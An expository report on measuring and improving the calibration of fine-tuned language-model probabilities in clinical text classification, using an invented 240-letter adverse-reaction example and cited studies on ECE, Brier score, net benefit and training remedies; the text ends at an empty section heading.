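# Calibration of language-model probabilities in medical text classification, and how to check it on small clinical datasets

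## What calibrated probabilities are, and why clinical decisions need them

Medical text classification is the sorting of clinical documents, such as progress notes, clinic letters and pathology reports, into predefined categories. The category may be a diagnosis, a degree of urgency, or a yes or no answer, such as whether a letter reports a side effect of a drug. Researchers increasingly use language models for this, which are neural networks trained on very large collections of text. They can fine-tune a model by training it further on labelled examples of the task, or prompt it by describing the task in ordinary words, sometimes with a few worked examples. Sakai and Lam (2026), in *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification*, reviewed 65 studies published between 2020 and September 2024, 28 of them from the last nine months of that period. Fine-tuning was the most common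 method, with 35 papers against 17 for prompting, and clinical notes were the most common kind of text.

A model of this kind can give a probability as well as a category. A clinician who sees "20%" beside a letter will reasonably assume that about one in five letters with that figure reports a reaction. A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the events they predict in this way. A model can rank letters by risk very well and still give percentages that are far off. The only way to find out is to compare the percentages with documents whose correct category is already known.

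### Why labelled clinical text is scarce

Such documents are hard to obtain in medicine. Villena, Bravo-Marquez and Dunstan (2025), in *NLP modeling recommendations for restricted data availability in clinical settings*, list patients' consent, privacy, secure access and the removal of identifying details as obstacles that come before anyone can read the documents. Labels are a separate obstacle, although they take almost no extra work when routine administration already records the answer. For one of their tasks, predicting the medical specialty of a Chilean referral, Villena and colleagues had 3.4 million training examples because each referral on the public waiting list is already assigned to a specialty.

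Someone with clinical training has to read a letter to decide whether it reports a drug reaction. Voluntary reports by hospital staff catch less than 1% of adverse drug events, according to Murphy, Klopotowska and colleagues (2023) in *Adverse drug event detection using natural language processing*. Pharmacists who review patients' charts can find up to twenty times as many, but this is too expensive for routine use. Most of the datasets in the 29 studies that Murphy and colleagues reviewed held hundreds or a few thousand documents, and one Spanish team needed about a year to label 75 documents.

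Two studies from 2026 show how slow expert labelling of clinical notes can be, and how often experts disagree. Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, wanted clinicians to judge whether the writer of an intensive-care note thought the patient was improving or deteriorating. They recruited fifteen clinicians over two years, and ten gave up. The remaining five took 15 months to label 300 notes, which the team had intended as a pilot, and all five agreed on only 32 of them. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, looked for side effects of cancer immunotherapy in clinical notes, a task closer to the letters considered here. They used 289 expert-labelled notes for development and testing. Research staff working by hand needed a median of about seven minutes per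 note to record six kinds of side effect, and their agreement on severity was poor (0.22 to 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

The disagreement is a problem for calibration as well as for the budget. If competent readers differ over which letters are positive, then the observed frequency we compare predicted probabilities against is somewhat uncertain.

### An example with 240 letters

The following invented example recurs in this report with the same numbers. A clinic has 240 letters from 160 patients, so some patients have more than one. Clinicians have read all the letters and found that 48, or 20%, report a drug reaction that needs review. The clinic sets aside 80 letters for testing, 16 of them positive, and uses the rest to build a model. At the pace of Gallifant and colleagues' staff, one person would need about 28 hours to read all 240 letters once, so the dataset's small size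 doesn't mean the clinic was careless.

The model then gives each of the 80 test letters a probability of a reaction. The letters fall into three groups:

| Group | Letters | Mean predicted probability | Positives expected | Positives observed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.08 |
| Middle | 20 | 0.40 | 8 | 5 | 0.25 |
| High | 10 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 7 | 0.70 |
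| All | 80 | 0.25 | 20 | 16 | 0.20 |

The expected number of positives in a group is the sum of its predicted probabilities. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that every letter in a group has the group's mean probability.

### Calibration and discrimination

The observed frequency rises across the groups from 0.08 to 0.25 to 0.70, so the model separates riskier letters from safer ones. This ability is called discrimination, and it measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, regardless of the probability values. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. In the example, 16 positive and 64 negative letters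 make 1,024 pairs. The model orders 657 pairs correctly and 87 wrongly, and ties on 280. Counting each tie as half a correct pair gives an AUROC of 0.78.

Halving every probability moves the groups to 0.025, 0.20 and 0.475. Every pair of letters keeps its order, so AUROC is still 0.78, but the probabilities are now too low overall. They add up to 10 positives when there are 16, and a letter that had a probability of 0.95 now has 0.475. Giving every letter a probability of 0.20 causes the opposite problem. The probabilities then match the overall frequency exactly but don't help anyone choose which letter to read first.

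Real models can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested ADNEX on 894 women. This model estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. It discriminated very well, with an AUROC of 0.91, yet the women had 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of its probabilities. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would make even a woman at extreme risk seem safe without changing the AUROC.

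### Measuring the gap

A reliability diagram, also called a calibration plot, shows predicted probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Analysts usually divide the cases into five or ten groups of equal size, or fit a smooth curve through the individual cases. In the example, the points are (0.05, 0.08), (0.40, 0.25) and (0.95, 0.70). The low group lies a little above the diagonal, and the middle and high groups lie well below it. At both ends of the scale, the predictions are closer to 0 or 1 than the outcomes justify, a pattern called overconfidence.

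Three single-number measures go with the diagram. The O/E ratio divides the observed number of positives by the number expected. With $y_i$ for the outcome of case $i$ (1 if positive, 0 if not) and $p_i$ for its predicted probability,

$$\text{O/E} = \frac{\sum_i y_i}{\sum_i p_i} = \frac{16}{20} = 0.8.$$

A ratio below 1 means that the model's probabilities are too high on average. The ratio can make a model look better calibrated than it is, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Here the low group has 1.5 more positives than expected and the other two groups together have 5.5 fewer, so the ratio reflects only the net shortfall of 4.

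The expected calibration error, or ECE, removes the cancelling by taking the size of each group's gap without its sign. It then averages the gaps, weighting each group by its number of cases. For groups $k$ of $n_k$ cases out of $N$, with mean prediction $\bar p_k$ and observed frequency $o_k$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert o_k - \bar p_k \rvert = \frac{50}{80}(0.03) + \frac{20}{80}(0.15) + \frac{10}{80}(0.25) = 0.0875.$$

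The average letter is therefore in a group whose predictions are off by almost nine percentage points. The largest gap, 25 points, is in the group of ten letters where the model is most confident, but it adds less to the total than the middle group's 15-point gap because the middle group has more letters. ECE also depends on how the letters are grouped, and in a test set of 80 letters, chance alone produces some gaps.

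The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A positive letter at 0.95 adds $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ to the sum, and a negative letter at 0.95 adds $0.95^2 = 0.9025$, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Lower scores are better. The model in the example has a Brier score of 0.133, whereas giving every letter 0.20 would score 0.16. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that no set of probabilities can score better on average than the true ones. Because it reflects both discrimination and calibration, a score of 0.133 alone doesn't show which of the two a model lacks.

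### From a probability to a decision

What a clinician does with a percentage depends on what is at stake. Suppose that reviewing a letter which really reports a reaction brings a benefit $B$, compared with leaving the letter on file, and that reviewing a letter without one does a harm $H$: an hour of somebody's time, a worried patient, perhaps a useful drug stopped for nothing. If the probability of a reaction is $p$, the expected gain from a review is

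$$pB - (1-p)H.$$

Review is worthwhile when this is at least zero, that is, when the odds $p/(1-p)$ are at least $H/B$. Solving for $p$ gives the action threshold:

$$t = \frac{H}{H+B}.$$

The benefit of catching a reaction is the harm avoided by not missing it. If a missed reaction is nine times as bad as a needless review, then $H=1$, $B=9$ and $t = 1/10$, and the clinic should review every letter with a predicted probability of at least 0.10. At this threshold, the clinic accepts up to nine needless reviews for each reaction it finds.

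Weighing the harms is a medical judgement, and reasonable people will differ over it. For ADNEX, where the decision is between conservative and more extensive surgery, 10% is a commonly recommended threshold, but clinicians from several countries named values from 5% to 40%. A clinician who uses 5% accepts nineteen unnecessary extensive operations for each malignant tumour correctly treated, while one who uses 40% accepts three for every two. Analysts sometimes choose the threshold from the data instead, taking the one with the highest sum of sensitivity (the share of positives caught) and specificity (the share of negatives left alone). Van Calster and colleagues reject this because it treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine.

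A threshold derived from harms refers to real frequencies, so the model's probabilities must match those frequencies. The rule "review from 0.10 upward" makes sense only if about one in ten letters scored 0.10 contains a reaction. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a prostate cancer model whose predictions have been divided by ten. A man whose risk is 40% hears that it is 4% and declines a biopsy he would have wanted. If the clinic's probabilities were divided by ten, the groups would sit at 0.005, 0.04 and 0.095. All 80 letters would fall below the threshold, so nobody would review them and the clinic would miss all 16 reactions, even though the AUROC would still be 0.78.

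*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham. Researchers had tested both on two million patients in the United Kingdom. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham selects 206. Choosing the model with the higher AUROC would therefore put nearly twice as many men forward for treatment.

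### Net benefit

Whether a model improves decisions at a given threshold is a question with a numerical answer. Net benefit counts the true positives (letters with a reaction that the clinic reviews) and subtracts the false positives (letters without one that it reviews anyway), after converting false positives into the same currency. The rate of exchange is the odds at the threshold:

$$\text{NB}(t) = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

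At $t = 0.10$ the odds are 1/9, so nine needless reviews cancel one reaction found. In the example the low group lies below the threshold and stays on file, while the clinic reviews the middle and high groups. That makes 12 true positives and 18 false positives:

$$\text{NB} = \frac{12}{80} - \frac{18}{80}\cdot\frac{1}{9} = 0.125.$$

The model's net benefit is meaningful only in comparison with the alternatives that need no model. Reviewing nothing has a net benefit of zero. Reviewing every letter finds all 16 reactions but requires 64 needless reviews, for a net benefit of $16/80 - (64/80)(1/9) = 0.111$. The model is better than both, but not by much. Compared with reviewing every letter, it saves the clinic 46 needless reviews but misses 4 reactions. Since each missed reaction is as bad as 9 needless reviews, the net saving is equivalent to 46 − (4 × 9) = 10 needless reviews per 80 letters.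 The clinic has to decide whether that justifies the effort of running a model.

By accuracy, the share of letters classified correctly, however, the model does worse than filing every letter unread. With the threshold at 0.10, it classifies 58 of 80 letters correctly, or 72.5%, while filing them all unread would be correct for 80%. Accuracy counts a missed reaction and a needless review as equal errors, but the threshold rests on the judgement that a missed reaction is nine times as bad. Accuracy can be misleading for ADNEX too. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities to fit the women in their test data, the O/E ratio went from 1.23 to 1.00 and the Brier score improved, yet accuracy at the 10% threshold fell from 0.79 to 0.69. The corrected probabilities were higher, so more women crossed the threshold, including many with benign tumours. A nine-to-one weighing of harms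 allows for these extra false positives, and net benefit barely changed (0.443 before, 0.444 after).

All 65 studies in Sakai and Lam's review used accuracy or related metrics. The published version of the ADNEX guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), instead recommends AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot showing the predicted probabilities separately for positive and negative cases.

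Net benefit can also show when using a model is worse than reviewing every letter. Suppose the clinic decides that a missed reaction is fifteen times as bad as a needless review. The threshold for review drops to 1/16, or 0.0625. The model gives the low group a probability of 0.05, so those letters still go unreviewed, although 8% of them were positive. The model's net benefit is 0.135, compared with 0.147 for reviewing everything. Taking the counts at face value, the clinic would do better without the model. The model ranks the letters the same way as it did at the higher threshold, and the loss comes entirely from 50 letters marked 0.05 that should have been marked 0.08.

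### How much calibration is enough

To rule out that kind of harm, a clinic needs to know how closely probabilities must match frequencies. In 2016, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues distinguished four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*.

A model has mean calibration if its average prediction equals the overall frequency. The clinic's model does not, because its average prediction is 0.25 and the frequency is 0.20. Mean calibration is a weak requirement, since a model that gives every letter a probability of 0.20 would meet it.

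Weak calibration adds a condition on the spread of the predictions. The test works on logits, where the logit of a probability $p$ is its log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. One fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's logit:

$$\text{logit}\,P(y=1) = a + b\cdot\text{logit}(p).$$

The coefficient $b$ is the calibration slope. A slope of 1 means that the spread of the probabilities is right, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. For the three groups of letters, the slope is about 0.56. Weak calibration holds when the slope is 1 and the intercept, fitted with the slope held at 1, is 0. However, the slope and intercept cannot describe every shape of calibration curve. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients whose risk depended on a strong interaction between two predictors, and fitted a logistic regression that left the interaction out. The slope was 1 and the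 intercept was 0 on those same patients, as is always the case for a standard logistic regression on its own training data, but the flexible calibration curve visibly deviated from the diagonal.

By "calibration", most people mean moderate calibration, which holds when, for every predicted probability $p$ that occurs, a share $p$ of the cases with that prediction is positive. This applies to each group of cases as a whole, so rates can differ within it. Among letters at 0.40, 40% report a reaction, but the rate might be 60% for the oncology letters in that group and 20% for the dermatology letters.

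Strong calibration also rules this out, because it requires the probability to be right for every combination of predictor values. Van Calster and colleagues call it utopian. In their simulations, four predictors with three values each gave 81 combinations. In a sample of 100 patients, many combinations contained only one person, so the observed frequency could only be 0 or 1. The plotted points were still scattered around the diagonal with 10,000 patients and settled on it only with ten million. In text, the predictors are the words. Nobody can check strong calibration on clinic letters, because almost every letter is unique and its observed frequency can only be 0 or 1.

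Fortunately, safe decisions do not depend on it. Van Calster and colleagues proved that a moderately calibrated model has, at any threshold, an expected net benefit at least as high as that of treating everyone or treating no one. The reasoning fits in a few lines. Take the letters with predicted probability $p$. Moderate calibration means that a share $p$ of them is positive, so reviewing one of them adds on average

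$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

to the net benefit. This is positive when $p$ is above the threshold and negative when $p$ is below it. A clinic that reviews from $t$ upward therefore collects all the gains and none of the losses. Reviewing everything collects the gains and the losses together, and reviewing nothing collects neither.

Weak calibration does not provide this guarantee, because a model with the right calibration slope and intercept can still give inaccurate probabilities near the decision threshold. The proof also applies only to averages over the population in which the model is calibrated, so the guarantee for a model calibrated at one hospital does not extend to another.

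If the clinic's model were moderately calibrated, it would give the three groups probabilities of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.70. At a threshold of 0.10, the same 30 letters would still go to review. At 0.0625, the low group would also exceed the threshold, so the clinic would review every letter. The model would then no longer do worse than reviewing everything, but it would do no better either. Moderate calibration guarantees only that a model does no harm compared with the better default. Even a model that gives every letter 0.20 meets that guarantee, with a net benefit equal to the better default's, so any benefit beyond that has to come from discrimination.

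## How fine-tuning on few medical texts distorts probabilities

The clinic has set aside 80 letters for testing, which leaves 160 to build its model, 32 of them positive. The usual approach is to take a pretrained language model, add a small output layer that scores each letter, and fine-tune the two together on the labelled letters. The resulting model may rank letters well, but its probabilities are often too extreme.

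### From a letter to a probability

Most of the studies below use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or a relative of it such as RoBERTa, BioBERT or SciBERT. These models are encoders, which split a text into words and parts of words and turn them into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the whole text. The encoder in the standard version of BERT has about 109 million adjustable weights and produces a vector of 768 numbers.

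The output layer multiplies each number in the vector $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$z = w \cdot h + b.$$

The score $z$ is the letter's logit. The sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of 4 gives 0.98. With more than two categories, the layer computes a logit $z_k$ for each one, and the softmax function divides each $e^{z_k}$ by the sum of them all, so the probabilities add up to 1.

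Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For a letter with label $y$ (1 if positive, 0 if not), the loss is

$$L = -\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right],$$

which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. A positive letter at 0.88 has a loss of 0.13, and the same letter at 0.12 has a loss of 2.13. Like the Brier score, cross-entropy is strictly proper, but that guarantee concerns the average over all the letters the clinic might ever receive. Training reduces the average over 160 particular letters, and the label of each is exactly 0 or 1.

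### Why the logits keep growing

What a training step does to a letter's logit depends on the slope of the loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - y.$$

For a positive letter the slope is $p-1$, which is always negative, so raising the logit always lowers the loss. A positive letter with a logit of 2 is already classified correctly, yet raising its logit to 4 cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.018, and raising it to 8 cuts the loss to 0.0003. Once every training letter is classified correctly, each doubling of $w$ and $b$ lowers the loss on all of them, so the loss has no minimum. The weights grow more slowly as $p$ approaches $y$, but they keep growing until the analyst stops training, often after five to fifteen passes through the data.

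The model fits new letters less well than the training letters. Suppose that 75% of the new letters with a logit of 2 are positive, although the model gives them a probability of 0.88. Their average loss is 0.63. If further training doubles the logit to 4, the probability rises to 0.98 and the average loss rises to 1.02, even though the same doubling reduced the loss on the training letters. Accuracy and AUROC stay the same, because doubling every logit keeps each letter on the same side of the 0.5 probability threshold and leaves the ranking of the letters unchanged.

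With few examples, the model is almost certain to classify every training letter correctly. A linear rule can separate any 160 points in 768 dimensions, however they are labelled, unless some of the points line up in a special way. The output layer alone could therefore fit the clinic's 160 letters perfectly even if the labels were random, and fine-tuning also adjusts the encoder's 109 million weights. A larger dataset contains groups of similar letters with different labels, which keep the logits small, but 160 letters will include few such groups. If four letters have nearly the same vector and three of them are positive, for example, their combined loss is lowest at a probability of 0.75, or a logit of only 1.1.

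Kim, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, measured how much the amount of training data affects calibration. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on three public datasets, using all the training texts and then a tenth of them, and averaged five runs each time. Their ECE, like that of most studies in this section, compares the probability the model gave its chosen category with how often that choice was right.

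| Dataset | Categories | Training texts (all / a tenth) | Accuracy, % (all / a tenth) | ECE, percentage points (all / a tenth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (questions by type) | 6 | 4,900 / 490 | 97.4 / 94.0 | 2.4 / 4.1 |
| SST2 (favourable or unfavourable film reviews) | 2 | 7,000 / 700 | 94.4 / 91.2 | 4.1 / 7.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups (posts by topic) | 20 | 9,100 / 910 | 86.0 / 76.6 | 9.5 / 11.4 |

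Calibration was worse with less training data on all three datasets. The clearest example is the film reviews, where accuracy fell by three points when the model was trained on a tenth of the texts. Its average confidence went from 98.5% to 98.7%, assuming that all the gaps between confidence and accuracy are due to overconfidence, so that average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. Even the smallest of these training sets had three times as many texts as the clinic's.

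### Two findings from 2020

Early studies of fine-tuned language models seemed to contradict each other. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same, and which continuation of a scene is most plausible. They described both models as calibrated in-domain, meaning on test texts from the same source as the training texts. On texts from other sources, the models' calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than the baselines'.

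In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), Kong, Jiang and colleagues reported what they called severe miscalibration in BERT. Its ECE on their six test sets ranged from 6.7 to 11.6 percentage points. On fifteen of the 20 Newsgroups topics, BERT was more accurate than an older convolutional network (87.4% against 83.9%), but its ECE was more than twice as high (9.5 against 4.0). BERT also assigned high probabilities to its predictions for posts from the other five topics, which were absent from training, so none of its categories could be right. Kong and colleagues attributed the miscalibration to the combination of very large models and limited labelled data.

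The amount of data probably explains part of the difference. *Calibration Meets Explanation* (2022), which reuses Desai and Durrett's results, says they used SWAG for the third task. SWAG has 73,546 training items with four possible answers each, whereas Kong and colleagues had between 7,010 and 22,552 training texts for 8 to 134 categories.

Task difficulty also matters, because a model's overconfidence cannot exceed its error rate. A model that is right 97.4% of the time can be overconfident by at most 2.6 points. Kim and colleagues' RoBERTa came close to that limit, with an ECE of 2.4 on the full TREC data. It must have assigned probabilities near 100% to nearly all its answers, and it looked well calibrated because nearly all of them were right. A clinic with 160 letters and a task on which clinicians themselves disagree has less data and a harder task, so Kong and colleagues' result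 is the better guide.

### Results that vary from run to run

Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same letters with different random seeds gives two different sets of probabilities. The seed determines the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training letters. It also controls dropout, a common precaution against overfitting that switches off random parts of the network at each step. Training on a different sample of 160 letters would change the model further.

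Sinha, Mickus and colleagues (2024) repeated each experiment in *Domain-specific or Uncertainty-aware models* with ten seeds. One task was to classify hospital discharge records by the patient's smoking status, using fewer than 400 training records and 104 test records. Plain BERT had an average ECE of 0.296, with a spread of 0.057 between seeds, so two teams using the same records and method could easily report ECEs of 0.24 and 0.35.

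This variation also makes each individual model worse. Suppose three seeds give a letter probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.25. The average is 0.60, and the confidence of the first model is an accident of its seed. For $M$ models with probabilities $p_m$ and average $\bar p$,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - y)^2 = (\bar p - y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - \bar p)^2.$$

The left side is the expected squared error of a model picked at random. It exceeds the squared error of the averaged prediction by exactly the variance between the models' predictions. If the letter is positive, the three models have an average squared error of 0.242, while their averaged prediction has a squared error of 0.160.

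### Rebalancing a rare class

Before training, analysts often try to correct an imbalance such as the clinic's 32 positive and 128 negative letters. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, lists the common methods. Undersampling discards negatives. Oversampling repeats positives or adds synthetic ones, as the popular SMOTE technique does. Class weights leave the data unchanged but multiply the loss on every positive case.

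All of these make positives commoner in training than they are in the clinic, and the probabilities shift accordingly. Take a group of similar letters of which a share $q$ is positive, and let $w$ be the weight on positives. The average loss is

$$-\left[\,w\,q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\,\right],$$

and it is lowest when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The weight multiplies the odds by $w$, which adds $\ln w$ to every logit. Balancing the clinic's classes means $w = 4$, whether the clinic uses a weight, includes each positive letter four times, or discards three quarters of the negatives.

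Suppose the model would have been calibrated without balancing, with probabilities of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.70 for the three groups of test letters. Balancing raises these to 0.26, 0.57 and 0.90. Summed over all 80 letters, the new probabilities give 33 expected positives, but there are only 16. Every letter's probability now exceeds the clinic's threshold of 0.10, so the clinic reviews them all, and its net benefit falls from 0.125 to 0.111, the same as if it reviewed every letter without a model.

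Van den Goorbergh and colleagues showed this for logistic regression in 2022. As *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) recounts, their undersampled, oversampled and SMOTE models strongly overestimated the probability of the rare class and had no higher AUROC. Rebalancing improved the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity, but only as much as moving the decision threshold. The review also cites Andersen and colleagues (2026), who found that rebalancing consistently worsened calibration and did not systematically improve discrimination across ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients. None of the 71 empirical studies in the review's corpus reports a measure of calibration, which may be why rebalancing is still used.

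A medical text study shows the same pattern. Cochrane, which reviews the evidence for treatments, publishes a plain-language summary with each review. Mijatović, Ursić and colleagues fine-tuned SciBERT to classify these summaries as "conclusive", "inconclusive" or "unclear" (*Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness Using Transformer-Based Models*, 2026). Of the 4,405 summaries in their dataset, 9.7% were conclusive, 27.3% inconclusive and 63% unclear. They undersampled the training data to 343 summaries per category, which made "conclusive" more than three times as common in training as in the full dataset, and "unclear" about half as common.

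On the test data, which kept the real proportions, SciBERT was overconfident about "conclusive" and, at least in the lower range of probabilities, underconfident about "unclear". Both errors are in the direction the formula predicts. The model's precision (0.43) and recall (0.58) also imply that it labelled about a third more summaries "conclusive" than the experts had. Mijatović and colleagues suggest class weights or oversampling for future work. Either would keep the texts that undersampling throws away, but would shift the probabilities just as far.

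The clinic does not need to balance its classes. It can train on letters in their real proportions and express its preference for catching reactions through the threshold, which already reflects the nine-to-one weighing of harms. If it has used a weight $w$, subtracting $\ln w$ from each logit should in principle undo the shift, but this may not be enough in practice. One of the simulation studies in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* found that recalibration could not always repair machine-learning models trained on rebalanced data.

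### Disputed labels

Cross-entropy with 0/1 labels treats every label as certain. If three of five clinicians find a reaction in a letter, a majority vote records a 1, and training pushes the letter's probability towards 1, although 0.6 would summarise their opinions more fairly. A clinic that keeps the individual votes can use 0.6 as the label. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit is then $p - 0.6$, so the logit stops growing at 0.41, where the probability is 0.6 and the loss is lowest. Clinicians seldom all agreed on Nagoor and colleagues' intensive-care notes, so most labels in a dataset like that would be fractions. The method requires several people to read each letter, which few clinics can arrange for all 160.

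Wrong labels in the test set also distort the measurement. If each letter in a group has a 98% chance of reporting a reaction, and readers mislabel 5% of the letters that report one and 5% of those that don't, the expected observed frequency is $0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.932$. A model that correctly gives these letters 0.98 will seem overconfident by about five points.

Such errors occur in carefully prepared data. In *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, Abumelha, AL-Malaise AL-Ghamdi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to find symptoms and other details in notes that medical students had written for a licensing examination. The expert annotators had marked "symptoms worsened 3 weeks" in one note but missed the equivalent phrase in another note on the same case. Abumelha and colleagues reviewed 1,430 features and found 68 that were counted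 as model errors only because the annotators had not marked them.

Labelling standards can also drift over time. Mijatović and colleagues tested SciBERT on 213 newer Cochrane summaries, labelled by a largely different team, and it was only 34% accurate. They suspect that the new team applied the criteria somewhat differently. The two experts who labelled the new summaries agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The share of summaries labelled "conclusive" had also risen from 9.7% to 20.7%, and this change in the mix of categories would by itself have left a model trained on the older summaries miscalibrated.

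### What different training choices achieve

Sinha and colleagues compared general language models with models pretrained on medical text, using BERT and BioBERT on three English datasets, and CamemBERT and its biomedical version on three French ones. The medical models usually classified better, but their ECE did not differ significantly from that of the general models. With an ordinary output layer, the medical model had the lower ECE on four datasets and the higher ECE on two.

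*From Uncertainty to Trust* (Azam, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) used datasets closer in size to the clinic's. After training on 152 clinical notes, ClinicalBERT had a better Brier score (0.080) than BERT (0.097) or RoBERTa (0.178). However, the three models ranked in the same order on classification, so better discrimination may explain the differences in Brier score. On 100 radiotherapy cases, with fifteen-shot training, general BERT did better than BioBERT and ClinicalBERT.

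Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, found that smaller models were often better calibrated in-domain and larger ones out-of-domain. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, found the same pattern in the standard and large versions of five models, except that on one of three tasks the large versions were better calibrated in-domain too. The clinic's test letters come from the same source as its training letters, so it has little reason to choose a large model for better calibration unless it also plans to use the model elsewhere.

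Other remedies change the training or average several predictions. The table gives the ECE in percentage points for four of them. The RoBERTa figures come from Kim and colleagues, and the BERT figures, which don't include ensembles, come from Kong and colleagues.

| Training choice | RoBERTa, TREC, 490 texts | RoBERTa, SST2, 700 texts | RoBERTa, 20 Newsgroups, 910 texts | BERT, 20 Newsgroups, 9,051 texts | BERT, Yahoo questions, 20,000 texts |
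|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 4.1 | 7.4 | 11.4 | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| Label smoothing | 3.4 | 6.0 | 11.4 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Mixing of examples | 2.2 | 6.5 | 11.2 | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Dropout at prediction time | 4.2 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Ensemble | 2.9 | 4.9 | 7.5 | – | – |

Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with less extreme values, for instance 0.95 and 0.05. The loss on a positive letter is then lowest at a logit of 2.9, so training does not push the logit higher. The table shows large gains for BERT and small ones for RoBERTa, except on 20 Newsgroups, where RoBERTa did not gain. One likely reason is that Kong and colleagues chose the strength of the smoothing by its effect on ECE, using thousands of additional labelled texts, while Kim and colleagues tuned for classification performance. The clinic does not have thousands of additional labelled letters, so it will probably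 see gains closer to the smaller ones.

Smoothing has a drawback when decisions depend on low probabilities, because it pulls predictions for letters that almost certainly report no reaction up towards 0.05, whatever their true risk. In a dataset with 20% positives, it also raises the average label from 0.20 to 0.23. This matters little at a threshold of 0.10 but a good deal at the clinic's alternative threshold of 0.0625.

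Mixup creates artificial training cases by averaging the vectors of two texts and their labels in the same proportion. A mixture of 70% of a positive letter and 30% of a negative one has the label 0.7, so the model also trains on labels between 0 and 1. Kong and colleagues refined mixup to stay close to real examples and added a penalty for confidence on texts unlike the training data. Their method lowered BERT's ECE on 20 Newsgroups to 4.4, below the result of any remedy in the table.

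Kim and colleagues also had some success with simpler changes to the wording, such as replacing words with synonyms and deleting words at random. These changes are riskier in clinical text, where deleting "no" from "no rash" reverses the meaning but leaves the label unchanged.

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several models fine-tuned from different seeds, which removes the variance between them. It was the only remedy in the table that substantially lowered RoBERTa's ECE on all three small datasets. But Xiao and colleagues found ensembles of five less helpful than dropout at prediction time. They suggest that models starting from the same pretrained weights make similar mistakes, which averaging cannot remove. Their training sets had between 25,000 and 392,702 items, however, and models trained on a few hundred texts probably differ more from one another. Kim and colleagues add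 that ensembles do poorly when every member has overfitted the training data, since averaging cannot remove shared overconfidence. The usual objection to ensembles is that they require more computation, but training each member on only 160 letters requires little.

An analyst can leave dropout switched on at prediction time, run each letter through a single model several times and average the predictions. In the table, this helps less than an ensemble does, and on TREC it doesn't help at all. Azam and colleagues used it for all their medical models but report no results without it, so we can't tell from their scores whether it improved anything.

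A Bayesian output layer gives each of its weights a probability distribution instead of a fixed value, and averages the predictions from random draws of those weights. This made calibration worse in Xiao and colleagues' tests, while in Sinha and colleagues' tests the effect depended on the dataset. With the medical encoders, the layer reduced ECE from 0.210 to 0.049 for French abstracts sorted by speciality, but raised it from 0.226 to 0.320 for the smoking records. Sinha and colleagues concluded that the task influenced the results far more than either medical pretraining or a Bayesian layer did.

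### When the probabilities are too cautious

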